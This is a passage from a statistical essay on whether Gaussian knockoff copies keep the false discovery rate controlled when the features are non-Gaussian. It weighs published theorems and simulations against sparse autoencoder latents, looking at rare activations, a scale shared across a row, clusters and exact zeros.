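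These rates leave out constants, and simulations suggest that they are very pessimistic. Fan and colleagues simulated 300 rows of 400 features from a multivariate t distribution and drew Gaussian knockoffs with the correct means and covariances. They used debiased lasso coefficients and a target false discovery rate of 0.2, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

| Degrees of freedom | FDR, linear model | FDR, logistic model |
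|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.238 | 0.175 |
| 10 | 0.190 | 0.162 |
| 20 | 0.206 | 0.186 |
| 50 | 0.195 | 0.169 |

The linear model had 50 relevant features, for which the formula requires the degrees of freedom $\nu$ to be far above 3 million, but in practice 10 were enough. The logistic results are encouraging for work on sentiment labels, but these features had no exact zeros.

Coupling cannot explain why Gaussian knockoffs would work for sparse latents, because even the best pairing leaves the Gaussian copies far from exact knockoffs. *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar problem for features that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the copies are independent standard Gaussians, the best pairing leaves a root-mean-square gap of about 0.64, however many rows there are. The same calculation for an on/off latent, rescaled to variance 1,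 gives 1.03 at an activation rate of 5% and 1.34 at 0.1%. Two independent draws have a gap of 1.41, so for a rare latent the best pairing is hardly better than a random one.

### Statistics that depend on two moments

The 2025 paper doesn't ask the copies to resemble exact knockoffs at all. It asks only that the null statistics be roughly symmetric, and its Theorem 1 sets three conditions:

1. For every $t$ up to some limit, the expected number of null statistics at or above $t$, divided by the expected number at or below $-t$, is close to 1.
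2. The actual numbers are close to the expected ones.
3. The threshold that the filter chooses is very likely to be below that limit.

The rest of the proof follows the exact case. The filter's rule keeps the number of null statistics at or below minus the threshold to at most a fraction $q$ of the list, and the three conditions ensure that there are about as many false discoveries as such statistics. (Both papers use the rule without the added 1, which makes little difference to a long list.)

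Gaussian copies can meet the symmetry condition for marginal correlations because of the central limit theorem. For an independent null feature, even a binary or skewed one, the sum $X_j^\top Y$ is approximately Gaussian, and the corresponding sum for its copy has the same mean and variance. Fan and colleagues note that copies made from non-Gaussian noise would also work, provided the noise meets the moment conditions.

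The approximation needs a small relative error, which is harder to achieve than a small absolute error. If 0.2% of null statistics lie above $t$ and 0.1% lie below $-t$, the difference is only 0.1 percentage points, but there are twice as many false discoveries as the filter estimates.

In a linear model, the error in a least-squares coefficient is a weighted sum of the noise terms in the label, so it is approximately Gaussian whatever the distribution of the features. Its variance depends on the inverse of the joint covariance matrix of the features and their knockoff copies. Gaussian knockoffs make that matrix symmetric under swapping a feature with its copy, so the coefficient errors for a null feature and its copy have approximately the same distribution. The debiased lasso works similarly when there are more features than rows.

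Fan and colleagues prove asymptotic FDR control for these three statistics: marginal correlations, least-squares coefficients and debiased lasso coefficients. For marginal correlations and independent features, they spell out two cases. Features that are ±1 qualify, even if there are many more features than rows. T-distributed features qualify with as few as three degrees of freedom according to the paper, but $p \log n$ has to be much smaller than $\sqrt n$. (Exactly three looks like a slip, since the proof requires a finite third moment and that distribution doesn't have one.)

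They expect that a statistic based on higher moments needs knockoffs that match those moments too. They advise choosing the statistic first and then matching as many moments as it uses, but they leave the proof to future work.

Their simulations used binary features made by thresholding correlated Gaussian variables at fixed values, with 150 to 600 rows and 300 or 600 features. They tried linear and nonlinear labels, marginal correlations and debiased lasso coefficients, and three strengths of correlation. At a target FDR of 0.2, the measured FDR ranged from 0.120 to 0.216 across all 48 combinations. This is good evidence that using binary features instead of Gaussian ones does little harm to FDR control. But the thresholds ranged from −1 to 1, so without correlation each feature equalled 1 on 16% to 84% of rows, while most SAE latents are active far less often.

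### The central limit theorem and rare latents

The Berry–Esseen theorem limits the error of the Gaussian approximation. For a standardised sum of $n$ independent terms with the same distribution, the error in any cumulative probability is at most

$$C\,\frac{\mathbb{E}|X-\mu|^3}{\sigma^3\sqrt n},$$

where $C$ is about 0.475. For an on/off latent with activation rate $a$, the fraction equals $(1-2a(1-a))/\sqrt{n\,a(1-a)}$. With 4,096 rows it is about 0.06 at a rate of 5% and 0.5 at 0.1%, so the error is at most about 0.03 and 0.23.

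Neither figure is very reassuring, because usually only a few per cent of null statistics lie beyond the threshold, so an error of 0.03 could be as large as the probability it affects. But the theorem covers the worst distribution with a given third moment, and for a simple latent we can calculate the error directly.

Suppose a null latent is independent of everything else and always has the same value when active. Half of the 4,096 labels are positive and half are negative, so $X_j^\top Y$ is proportional to the number of active rows with positive labels minus the number with negative labels. At a rate of 0.1%, the latent is active on about four rows, and this difference is exactly zero about 20% of the time. The knockoff copy's sum is Gaussian with the same variance. The table shows the resulting balance between positive and negative values of $W_j$, with the threshold in standard deviations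 of the sum.

| Threshold | Positive null values for each negative one |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.9 |

Up to 2 standard deviations, the comparison slightly favours the copy, which is the safe direction. Beyond that, it favours the latent, because a difference of four counts has heavier tails than a Gaussian. For a latent active on 5% of rows, the ratio stays within a few per cent of 1 up to 3 standard deviations.

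So the number of real signals matters, as it does in the third condition of the theorem. Many strong signals let the filter stop at a low threshold, where the signs are nearly balanced. In the proof, the symmetry has to extend to the point where a fraction $q\,a/(2p)$ of null statistics remain, where $a$ is the number of strong signals. With 512 latents and $q = 0.1$, that point is at about 2 standard deviations for 100 strong signals and about 3 for 10. A list as long as Enkhbayar's 129 would put the threshold where the signs are nearly balanced if the study had used marginal correlations and independent latents, but a short list of rare latents would not. Latents whose active values vary a lot would also have heavier tails than in this example.

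### Two experiments with HIV mutations

Both research groups that developed these methods have tested Gaussian knockoffs on the same kind of real binary data, in which each feature records whether an HIV sample has a particular mutation.

Fan and colleagues looked for mutations linked to resistance to seven drugs. The data for each drug had 328 to 842 samples and 147 to 207 mutations. In each of 100 runs, they drew 200 samples and ran the knockoff filter at a target FDR of 0.2, then averaged the results. The debiased lasso kept the measured FDR below the target for every drug but found the fewest true mutations. With marginal correlations, the measured FDR slightly exceeded the target in a few cases. For APV, it was 0.174 with marginal correlations and 0.09 with the debiased lasso.

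Distance correlation picks up nonlinear relationships, so it isn't a function of only the first two moments. It had the highest power of the statistics tested, and its FDR was also near or below the target in most cases (0.125 for APV). Gaussian knockoffs can therefore work for statistics that the theorem doesn't cover.

The weak point is the definition of a false discovery. Fan and colleagues counted a mutation as a true discovery if its position was on an expert panel of mutations that drug treatment selects for. A relevant mutation therefore counts as a false discovery if the panel omits it, and a redundant one counts as true if the panel includes it. These FDR figures measure agreement with the panel and could differ under the formal definition of a null feature.

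In *Deep Knockoffs*, Romano, Sesia and Candès (2018) avoided this problem by simulating the response. They generated it from 150 real mutation features in 1,431 samples, using a linear model with 30 non-zero coefficients, so they knew which features were null. They compared Gaussian copies with copies from a neural network, using coefficients from an elastic net, which is a lasso with an additional squared penalty. On random subsets of 200 or 300 samples, at a target FDR of 0.1, the Gaussian copies were "slightly too liberal", while the network's copies controlled the FDR.

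In simulations that kept all 1,431 rows fixed and generated a response for each, the Gaussian copies also appeared to control the FDR. This may be partly because averages over more rows are closer to Gaussian, by the central limit theorem, but the two designs also differ in whether the features vary between runs.

The *Deep Knockoffs* result deserves more weight here, because we know for certain which of its features are null and its statistic is closer to the penalised regression in Enkhbayar's study. It suggests that with real binary features the excess is small but not always zero. The features were also fairly easy, since half were the most common mutations in the data and half were already known to affect resistance.

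Romano and colleagues report two more cases in which Gaussian copies did about as well as exact ones. One used simulated genetic variants with values 0, 1 and 2, leaving out any whose rarer version had a frequency of 10% or less. The other used a mixture of three Gaussian distributions that had the same mean and variances and differed only in their correlations. Each feature on its own was therefore exactly Gaussian, so this result is only weak evidence about how well Gaussian copies would work for latents whose values form separate clusters.

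### Copies fitted to the same data

Researchers often estimate the means and covariances from the same rows they analyse, as Enkhbayar did. Barber and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, but in practice it seems to do little harm and may even make the method more conservative. Romano and colleagues report that when the fitted distribution follows the sample too closely, the copies typically give fewer false discoveries than expected and somewhat less power, though they say nobody had rigorously explained why.

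Gaussian knockoffs often work on non-Gaussian features, perhaps partly because they match the covariances in the sample itself. The original knockoff method of Barber and Candès matches them exactly. It assumes nothing about the distribution of the features, but it requires a linear model with Gaussian noise.

In *ARK*, Fan and colleagues tested same-sample fitting with 400 Gaussian features and 150 to 500 rows. At a target of 0.2, the FDR was between 0.186 and 0.211 for a linear model and between 0.142 and 0.207 for a logistic one. Their theory allows same-sample fitting for debiased lasso coefficients if the precision matrix is sparse, but generally requires a separate sample for marginal correlations when features are correlated. They also cite a 2024 result by Niu and others that a related test could have an arbitrarily inflated error rate when it learned the feature distribution from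 the same data. Same-sample fitting is therefore not safe for every statistic. The favourable simulations also used either Gaussian features or a method with strong penalties.

Fan and colleagues outline an extension of the moment-matching result to estimated moments, but it needs an accurate estimate of the precision matrix. For 512 independent latents and 4,096 rows, the smallest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix is 0.42. Its inverse is 2.4 instead of 1, an error of 140% in that direction. A shrunken or sparse estimate could be much more accurate.

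### The conditions at 4,096 rows and 512 latents

Plugging in the numbers shows whether a theorem could plausibly explain good behaviour in a study as large as Enkhbayar's, although a condition about the limit as the sample grows can't strictly hold or fail at one sample size.

| Requirement | Value with $n$ = 4,096 and $p$ = 512 |
|---|---|
| Least squares: more than $2p$ rows | 4,096 rows against 1,024 |
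| Marginal correlations, heavy tails: $p\log n$ far below $\sqrt n$ | 4,260 against 64 |
| Marginal correlations, light tails: $\log p$ far below $n^{1/50}$ | 6.2 against 1.2 |
| Debiased lasso by coupling, one relevant latent: $(\log p)^{5/2}$ far below $\sqrt n$ | 97 against 64 |
| Debiased lasso by moment matching, one relevant latent: $(\log np)^7$ far below $\sqrt n$ | 138 million against 64 |

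Only the row-count requirement for least squares is met. With 512 latents, the two sides of the heavy-tailed condition are equal at 87 million rows, so meeting it would take far more. That condition also requires a strong enough signal. With three finite moments, the relevant latents would need a correlation with the label of about 7 times an unspecified constant, which is impossible unless the constant is below about 0.15. For light tails, the required correlation is a more reasonable 0.11 times a constant.

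On/off latents have light tails because their values are bounded, but the constants in the proofs get worse as the activation rate falls. The least-squares theorem also restricts how features can depend on each other. Either the features must be linear mixtures of independent components, or quantities such as the length of a row must vary little between rows. A topic that switches on dozens of latents at once would make both conditions harder to meet.

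None of these theorems covers the statistic Enkhbayar used, the ordinary coefficient of a logistic regression with a lasso penalty. *ARK* has an extension to logistic models, but it uses debiased coefficients. An ordinary lasso coefficient is often exactly zero and isn't approximately Gaussian, so the proofs don't carry over directly.

There is still some reason to expect similar behaviour. In a penalised logistic regression, a column gets a non-zero coefficient only if

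$$\Big|\sum_i X_{ij}(Y_i - \hat p_i)\Big|$$

reaches a level set by the penalty, where $Y_i$ is 0 or 1 and $\hat p_i$ is the fitted probability of a positive label. This is again a sum over thousands of rows. But the fitted probabilities depend on the other columns, and the regression gives more weight to rows where the prediction is uncertain. The result can therefore depend on how three or more latents occur together, which Gaussian copies don't reproduce.

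The assumption of a linear model also matters when latents are correlated. A null latent and its Gaussian copy have the same covariance with the label if the label is a linear function of the latents plus independent noise, or if the null latent's average given the other latents is a linear function of them, as it always is for Gaussian features. A yes-or-no label generally breaks the first condition, and SAE latents can break the second.

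The central limit theorem doesn't help when the sums for a latent and its copy have different means. The opposed pair from earlier, $\max(g,0)$ and $\max(-g,0)$ for a standard Gaussian $g$, is an example. Let the label be positive whenever the first latent exceeds 0.25. The second latent is null, because the first one determines the label. Its correlation with the label is −0.56, while the correlation of its Gaussian copy, under Enkhbayar's rule for $D$, is only −0.33. Over 4,096 rows, a sample correlation typically varies by less than 0.02, so the null latent would beat its copy practically every time, and adding rows makes the false discovery more certain.

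## When Gaussian knockoffs fail

The opposed pair has only two latents, and it is easy to make such a small example fail. Simulations with 30 to 1,000 features are a fairer test. Gaussian knockoffs failed to control the FDR in some of them but controlled it in others that looked just as far from Gaussian.

### Which simulations failed

Romano and colleagues tested several distributions of 100 features. The label was always a linear function of 30 features plus Gaussian noise, and the target FDR was 0.1. They estimated the covariance matrix from 10,000 separate rows and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. With 150 labelled rows and an elastic net, Gaussian copies controlled the FDR for the equal-mean Gaussian mixture and the simulated genetic variants described earlier.

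Gaussian copies failed in two other designs, both with 200 labelled rows and ridge regression, whose squared penalty shrinks coefficients without setting any to zero. One used a multivariate t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, in which the features in each row share a random scale, as in the *ARK* simulations. The other used a "sparse Gaussian", for which Romano and colleagues picked 30 of the 100 features at random in each row, gave them all the same Gaussian value and set the rest to zero. They plot the error rates without listing them, but write that Gaussian copies can fail "quite spectacularly" in such cases.

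The regression changed along with the distribution, so these results alone don't show which caused the failures. *Multivariate rank via entropic optimal transport* (Bin Masud, Werenski and colleagues, 2022) used one regression throughout, a lasso with a small fixed penalty. Its experiments ran 500 repetitions, again with 200 labelled rows and a target FDR of 0.1, but with 20 relevant features instead of 30. As before, Gaussian copies controlled the FDR for an equal-mean mixture and failed on the t distribution, but this time they passed on the sparse Gaussian. The neural-network copies of Romano and colleagues, retrained without one term of their objective, failed on the sparse Gaussian, where they had passed before.

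Roquero Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Knockoffs for the Mass*, found that Gaussian knockoffs can fail when the data form several clusters. They drew 30 features from a mixture of three correlated Gaussians. Ten features determined a binary label, ten were nulls correlated with those, and ten were independent nulls. At a target FDR of 0.2, knockoffs from a single Gaussian gave an average FDR of 0.56 over 40 runs, compared with 0.18 for knockoffs from a fitted mixture.

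Among the tests where false-discovery control held, the features look least Gaussian in *Relaxing the Assumptions of Knockoffs by Conditioning* (Huang and Janson, 2019). Huang and Janson rounded 1,000 correlated Gaussian features to the nearest multiple of 2, so that 68% of the values were 0 and nearly all the rest were −2 or 2. With 2,001 to 4,000 rows, the false discovery rate stayed at or below the target of 0.2.

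| Features | Regression | Target FDR | Gaussian copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture, equal means | elastic net | 0.1 | controlled |
| Gaussian mixture, equal means | lasso | 0.1 | controlled |
| Simulated genetic variants | elastic net | 0.1 | controlled |
| Gaussian rounded to multiples of 2 | lasso | 0.2 | controlled |
| Multivariate t, 3 degrees of freedom | ridge | 0.1 | too high |
| Multivariate t, 3 degrees of freedom | lasso | 0.1 | too high |
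| Sparse Gaussian | ridge | 0.1 | too high |
| Sparse Gaussian | lasso | 0.1 | controlled |
| Three correlated Gaussian clusters | logistic | 0.2 | 0.56 |

Huang and Janson's simulation with rounded Gaussian features is weaker evidence than the features' odd shape suggests, because their copies would probably have controlled the FDR with almost any features. The copies reproduce the sample's means and covariances exactly. Huang and Janson prove that such copies control the FDR if either the features are Gaussian or the label is a linear function of the features plus Gaussian noise, provided that the statistic uses the data only through means and covariances. Their simulated label was linear with Gaussian noise, and their lasso met the condition on the statistic, except that they chose its penalty by cross-validation.

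### A scale that all features share

Heavy tails alone can't explain the failure on the t distribution. Fan and colleagues' theorem for marginal correlations covers independent t-distributed features with little more than 3 degrees of freedom. A histogram of one such feature looks the same as that of one column of the multivariate t, but in the multivariate t, all the features tend to be large in the same rows.

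This effect is strong with 3 degrees of freedom, where the 10% of rows with the largest scale account for about 56% of the total variance. The effect also appears in the lengths of the rows after whitening, a linear transformation that removes the correlations and gives every variable a variance of 1. With 100 Gaussian features, 95% of whitened rows have a length between 8.6 and 11.4. For the multivariate t, the corresponding range is about 3 to 22.

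The sparse Gaussian has the same problem. If $\eta$ is the common value before scaling, the length of a whitened row is exactly $10|\eta|$, so 95% of rows have lengths between 0.3 and 22. In the equal-mean mixture, typical lengths in the three components are roughly 9, 10 and 11, close to those from a single Gaussian.

Covariances don't capture a shared scale. If $X_j = r\,G_j$, where the $G_j$ are independent standard Gaussians and $r$ is the scale of the row, then any two features are uncorrelated but their magnitudes are linked. For features with mean 0 and variance 1, a simple measure of this link is

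$$m_{jk} = \mathbb{E}[X_j^2 X_k^2].$$

It equals 1 for independent features and $1 + 2\rho^2$ for jointly Gaussian features with correlation $\rho$. For features that share only a scale $r$, it equals $\mathbb{E}[r^4]$. For a multivariate t, that is 1.3 at 10 degrees of freedom, 3 at 5 degrees of freedom, and infinite at 3 degrees of freedom.

### How a shared scale favours null features

Suppose the features share a scale and are otherwise independent, and the label is a linear function of some of them plus noise. We rescale the label to variance 1 and let $f$ be the fraction of that variance that comes from the relevant features. We then compare the marginal correlations of a null feature $X_j$ and its Gaussian copy with the label.

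In a row with a large scale, the relevant features are large, so the label tends to be large. The null feature is also large in that row. Its product with the label has mean zero, because its sign is random, but the product can be far from zero in either direction. The Gaussian copy ignores the scale of the row. Over all rows, the variances of the two products are

$$\operatorname{Var}(X_j Y) = 1 + f\,(\mathbb{E}[r^4] - 1), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\tilde X_j Y) = 1.$$

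The sum $X_j^\top Y$ therefore varies more than the copy's sum. Since $W_j$ is the difference between their absolute values, it is positive more often than negative, and its positive values tend to be larger in magnitude.

The table gives the number of positive null values for each negative one when half of the label's variance comes from relevant features. In the second column, half the data rows have a standard deviation of 3 and half have 1, as in the earlier example of tokens of different sizes. In the third, one data row in ten has values 3.3 times as large as those in the other rows. The threshold is in standard deviations of the copy's sum.

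| Threshold | Half the rows 3 times as large | One row in ten 3.3 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 35 |

By the earlier arithmetic, a ratio of 3 could mean about 33 false discoveries in a list like Enkhbayar's. More rows wouldn't help, because both sums grow at the same rate, so the ratio of their variances stays the same. In this respect a shared scale is worse than the rare latents of the previous section, where extra rows bring the sums closer to Gaussian.

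If each feature has its own independent scale, each column can have equally heavy tails without this effect. A null feature's magnitude is then unrelated to the label, and both products have variance 1.

A regression can remove much of the problem by explaining the signal. In a linear model, the error in a least-squares coefficient depends on the noise in the label, and that noise doesn't grow with the scale of the row. But both papers fitted 200 columns (100 features and 100 copies) to 200 rows. Least squares is extremely unstable with as many columns as rows, and a penalty strong enough to stabilise it leaves part of the signal unexplained. The unexplained part is larger in rows with a large scale, so it favours null originals over their copies, as the label does above.

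The damage can be mild with a different statistic, the debiased lasso, which the *ARK* simulations used. In the linear model, the FDR was only moderately above its target with 5 degrees of freedom and slightly below it with 10. Those simulations also used the correct covariances, whereas Romano and colleagues had to estimate theirs from data with infinite fourth moments. Sample covariances are unreliable for such data even with 10,000 rows, so estimation error may account for some of the failure they observed.

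### The sparse Gaussian step by step

In the sparse Gaussian, an active feature equals $\sqrt{100/30}\,\eta \approx 1.83\,\eta$, which gives every feature a variance of 1. Two given features are both active with probability $\tfrac{30}{100}\cdot\tfrac{29}{99}$, so their correlation is

$$\frac{100}{30}\cdot\frac{30}{100}\cdot\frac{29}{99} = \frac{29}{99} \approx 0.29.$$

Here, one active feature reveals the exact values of the other 29. If the features were Gaussian, a correlation of 0.29 would mean that one feature explains about 9% of another's variance. The measure $m_{jk}$ is 2.9, compared with 1.2 for Gaussian features with the same correlation.

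The correlations are low enough to set every entry of $D$ to 1, which makes each copy uncorrelated with its original. The Gaussian formula then gives

$$\tilde X_j \sim \begin{cases} \mathcal N(0,\ 0.60) & \text{if feature } j \text{ is active,}\\ \mathcal N(0.76\,\eta,\ 0.60) & \text{if feature } j \text{ is zero.}\end{cases}$$

So the copy follows the common value only in the rows where the original doesn't. It also has the same amount of noise in every row, even when $\eta$ is close to zero and all the real features are tiny.

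A penalised regression may leave some signal unexplained. This leftover signal is proportional to $\eta$ because every active feature is. If its sign is random and unrelated to whether feature $j$ is active, its product with a null original has 1.67 times the variance of its product with the copy. If half of the residual is noise, the factor is 1.43. Both values lie between the two cases in the table above (1.32 and 2.13), so null signs are positive more often than negative.

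This tilt is moderate and depends on how much signal the regression leaves unexplained. That might be why the ridge regression failed and the lightly penalised lasso passed, although the two papers also differed in the number of relevant features. The same lasso failed on the t distribution, where the link between magnitudes is much stronger.

The sparse Gaussian also affects what "false discovery" means. Exactly 30 of its 100 features are active, so any 99 features determine the last one. If 30 of those 99 are active, the last is zero, and if 29 are active, it equals their common value. No feature adds information once the others are known, so all 100 are null by the formal definition, and an exact knockoff would have to be identical to its original. Romano and colleagues instead count a feature as null if its coefficient in the simulated label is zero. That is a sensible way to score a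 method, but any copies that led to discoveries in this design can't have been exact, even if they "controlled" the FDR. Romano and colleagues acknowledge that their network's copies were not exact.

### What the moment-matching theorems exclude

The theorems of Fan and colleagues are consistent with these failures because their conditions rule out a shared scale. For marginal correlations with independent features, the magnitudes of different features can't be linked at all. For least squares, the multivariate t meets neither of the two alternative conditions given earlier, because it isn't a linear mixture of independent components and its whitened lengths, which range from 3 to 22, vary far too much. The theorems can still cover binary features because independent components may have distributions with unusual shapes.

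The theorem for the debiased lasso excludes the t distribution because it requires tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. It also excludes the sparse Gaussian, because its conditions must hold as the number of features grows. The largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix must stay bounded, and in the sparse Gaussian it equals the number of active features, here 30, so that number can't keep growing with the total. But if it stays fixed, the active values must grow to keep the variance at 1, which violates the condition on tails.

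### Yes-or-no labels

The variance argument applies only when the label, or its residual, has a larger magnitude in rows with a large scale. A balanced label coded as −1 or 1 has the same magnitude in every row. The products $X_jY$ and $\tilde X_jY$ then have the same variance, and if they also have the same mean, a shared scale does not harm marginal correlations.

Something similar holds for logistic regression, because the difference between a yes-or-no label and its predicted probability never exceeds 1. In the *ARK* simulations, reducing the degrees of freedom from 50 to 5 raised the FDR by about 0.04 in the linear model, but by less than 0.01 in the logistic one. With 100 runs each, these differences are only suggestive. Enkhbayar's sentiment labels may therefore give some protection against a shared scale. Enkhbayar's regression also had four times as many rows as columns, while the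 simulations that failed had equal numbers.

But binary labels don't protect against every kind of misspecification. The experiment by Roquero Gimenez and colleagues used a binary label, and its FDR was still almost three times the target. They report that the correlated null features had fairly large coefficients, while their copies had coefficients near zero. The features were correlated within each cluster, but the covariance matrix of the whole sample was nearly diagonal, so the Gaussian copies were generated as if the features were almost independent.

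Logistic regression could turn this into false discoveries because it gives more weight to rows with uncertain predictions. If most of those rows belong to one cluster, the correlations within that cluster matter more than the average over the whole sample.

### Heavy tails

Heavy tails in individual columns are a fairly minor problem if the extreme values occur in different rows and there are enough rows for the sums to be nearly Gaussian. They are a serious problem for linear models with numerical labels if many features are extreme in the same rows.

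The size differences between tokens in GPT-2 and DINOv3 suggest that residual-stream activations can have a strong shared scale. A Gaussian surrogate for raw GPT-2 activations is therefore riskier than the kurtosis of single coordinates indicates. Massive activations add to the risk when several coordinates spike together on the first token, which is another reason to drop that token.

SAE latents can share a scale set by the size of the residual-stream vector. The encoder multiplies this vector by fixed weights, so a token with a larger vector tends to have larger values in all its active latents, unless the SAE rescales its inputs first.

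Pooling can create a shared scale even when single tokens have none, because averages over short texts vary more than averages over long ones. If tokens are independent, and half the sentences have 10 tokens and half have 40, every latent's average has four times as much variance in the short sentences. $m_{jk}$ is then 1.36 for two unrelated latents. This is lower than the 1.64 in the first case of the table above, but real texts can differ more in length.

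### Exact zeros

Most of the evidence on discrete features is reassuring, including the tests on thresholded binary features and simulated genetic variants, but tests on common binary features reveal little about sparse latents that fire together. A binary feature that equals 1 half the time is always exactly one standard deviation from its mean, so its distance from the mean can't vary with that of other features. In contrast, a latent that is on for 5% of rows is 4.4 standard deviations from its mean when on and 0.2 when off.

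TopK latents resemble the sparse Gaussian because a fixed number are active on each token. If the sparse Gaussian is changed so that exactly 30 of 100 features are still active but each active feature has its own independent Gaussian value, the features are uncorrelated and $m_{jk}$ is 0.98, slightly below the value for independent features. The tilt in the original design therefore comes from the common value $\eta$, not from the fixed number of active features. Active TopK latents normally have different values, so the resemblance is a reason to test Gaussian copies on them, but it doesn't prove that the copies fail.

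The fixed number of active latents makes exact knockoffs harder to construct if the analysis includes every latent. The other latents then normally determine whether a given one is active, so an exact knockoff must be active in the same rows as its original. A Gaussian knockoff, however, is active in every row.

Groups of rare latents that fire together are more worrying. Suppose two latents are active on the same 5% of rows, and their active values are independent with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Their correlation is 0.79, so Gaussian copies reproduce a strong relationship. But $m_{jk}$ is about 18, compared with 2.3 for Gaussian variables with that correlation. A copy keeps some of this dependence because it has to stay fairly close to its original, but its noise is the same size in every row. Feature splitting could produce such groups, and so could topics that activate many latents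 at once.

### Several clusters

Whether clusters with equal means cause harm depends on how much their correlations differ. In the mixture of Romano and colleagues, neighbouring features have correlations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in the three components. The average is 0.5, and $m_{jk}$ is 1.55, compared with 1.50 for a single Gaussian, so a Gaussian copy misses very little.

Suppose instead that two features have a correlation of 0.9 in half the rows and −0.9 in the other half. Their overall correlation is zero, so Gaussian copies treat the features as independent, but $m_{jk}$ is 2.62 instead of 1. As in the earlier coin-flip example, histograms of single columns would not reveal the problem.

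The effect of widely separated cluster centres is less clear. Roquero Gimenez and colleagues don't report the distances between their clusters, and the clusters also had different covariance matrices. Their FDR of 0.56 therefore doesn't show that separation was the cause. In another experiment, they drew features from mixtures of t distributions and made copies from Gaussian mixtures. When the Gaussian mixtures had enough components, the FDR was at or below the target of 0.2. This is probably partly because a t distribution is itself a mixture of Gaussians with different scales, so extra components can approximate both the clusters and the shared scale.

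A calculation suggests that separation alone can be harmless. Suppose that 100 features are all near −1 in half the rows and near +1 in the other half, with independent Gaussian deviations of standard deviation 0.3. Every column has two clear modes. The features have correlations of about 0.92, and with the largest equal entries in $D$, the Gaussian formula gives almost exactly

$$\tilde X_j \approx 2\bar X - X_j,$$

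where $\bar X$ is the average of the 100 features in that row. Since $\bar X$ is very close to the cluster centre, each copy is a mirror image of its original on the other side of that centre. A feature 0.2 above the centre has a copy about 0.2 below it. The deviations are symmetric, so this is nearly a valid knockoff despite the two modes. The cost is lower power, because each copy has a correlation of about 0.83 with its original.

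The result depends on many features identifying the cluster and on both clusters having the same spread. If one cluster has a larger spread, its rows have a larger scale, and the variance problem returns. If only a few latents indicate which cluster a row belongs to, a linear formula can't locate the centre accurately, and a null latent and its copy can differ in their average relationship with the label, as in the opposed pair. SAE latents that respond to one narrow topic are probably closer to this second case. A simulation that moved the centres apart while keeping the covariances within clusters fixed would show how much separation matters at realistic sparsity.

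## Which surrogate distributions could replace the Gaussian

A better surrogate for SAE latents has to match properties that means and covariances don't capture: the share of exact zeros, the sizes of active values, which latents fire together, and any scale shared by the latents in a row. It also has to match these properties conditional on the other latents. For example, a copy that fires on 5% of rows overall is still a bad control if it fires at the same rate whether or not related latents are active.

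The copies must also differ from their originals, and how much they can differ depends on how well the other latents predict the original. Suppose an on/off latent fires on 5% of rows, and the other latents show that all of these rows lie within a particular tenth of the data. The latent then fires on half the rows in that tenth. A copy drawn with the same odds fires on only half of the rows where the original does, so the two still differ substantially. But if the other latents determine exactly when the latent fires, as in the sparse Gaussian, a copy drawn from the correct distribution is identical to its original. Gaussian copies would differ more from such a latent, but only because they are drawn from the wrong distribution.

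### Mixtures and hidden variables

Roquero Gimenez and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture, which gave an FDR of 0.18 where a single Gaussian gave 0.56. To copy a row, their method draws a cluster at random, using the probability of each cluster given that row, and then applies the Gaussian knockoff formula with that cluster's mean and covariance. They proved that the copies are exact if the mixture is correct. A mixture can also represent a shared scale, as in the t distribution.

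Roquero Gimenez and colleagues point out that Gaussian mixtures can approximate any continuous distribution, but a latent's distribution isn't continuous, because the latent is exactly zero in many rows. A cluster could fix some latents at zero, but their copies would then be zero in the same rows. If every cluster stood for one set of active latents, each copy would have the same zeros as its original, and only its nonzero values could differ. There would also be far too many clusters, since 512 latents have about $10^{17}$ possible sets of eight.

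The same paper has a more general method that suits latents better. It covers models in which hidden variables generate the features. In the simplest case, each row has a hidden topic $k$, and the latents are independent once the topic is known. The generator draws a topic given the row's latents, then draws every copy afresh from its distribution for that topic. The joint probability of originals and copies is

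$$\sum_k P(k) \prod_j P_j(x_j \mid k)\, P_j(\tilde x_j \mid k).$$

Swapping any $x_j$ with $\tilde x_j$ leaves this unchanged, so swap symmetry holds exactly. Nothing here has to be Gaussian. Each $P_j$ can have a spike at zero and any distribution of active values, and the hidden variable can include the row's scale or the text's length. *New perspectives on knockoffs construction* (2021) also builds knockoffs from conditional independence, and uses simulation when the required distributions have no closed form.

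The copies can differ considerably from their originals. If a topic covers a quarter of the rows, and a latent fires on 20% of those rows and on no others, the latent's correlation with its copy is only 0.16.

Of the exact samplers, this one seems the most promising for latents, but it depends heavily on the hidden variables. The "superb" latent and the exclamation-mark latent may be correlated even among reviews on the same topic. If the model leaves out that correlation, the copy of the exclamation-mark latent will track the real signal less closely than the original does, so a null latent can look important. Pairs produced by feature splitting would need their own hidden variables.

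Hidden Markov models also have fast exact samplers. They work well for genetic variants along a chromosome, where a hidden state changes gradually from one position to the next. SAE latents are numbered arbitrarily, so a row of activations has no comparable sequence.

### Active or not, then how strongly

A two-part model first decides whether a feature is zero and then, if it isn't, how large it is. *ZIPG-SK* (Tang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) builds such a model for counts of gut bacteria and other sequencing data. Each count is zero with some probability and otherwise follows a Poisson distribution with a random rate. A Gaussian copula links the features. Each row has a hidden Gaussian vector, and each entry of that vector determines one count. For a latent active on 5% of rows, a hidden value below 1.645 would give a zero and a higher one would give an active value.

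They tested the method on pairs of simulated datasets with 400 samples each and 200 to 1,000 features, a tenth of which were related to a binary label. Over 50 runs, the method's FDR stayed close to the 0.2 target, while the FDR with standard model-X copies sometimes exceeded it.

However, the method draws its synthetic rows independently of the real rows, and Romano and colleagues explain why such rows aren't knockoffs. Like shuffled columns, they are uncorrelated with the real signals. Suppose a null latent correlates at 0.5 with a real signal, which correlates at 0.4 with the label. In a linear model, the null latent then correlates at 0.2 with the label, while its synthetic counterpart has no correlation with it. With 4,096 rows the difference is about 13 standard errors, so the null latent almost always scores higher than its counterpart. The simulated FDR is therefore weak evidence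 when latents are strongly related to one another.

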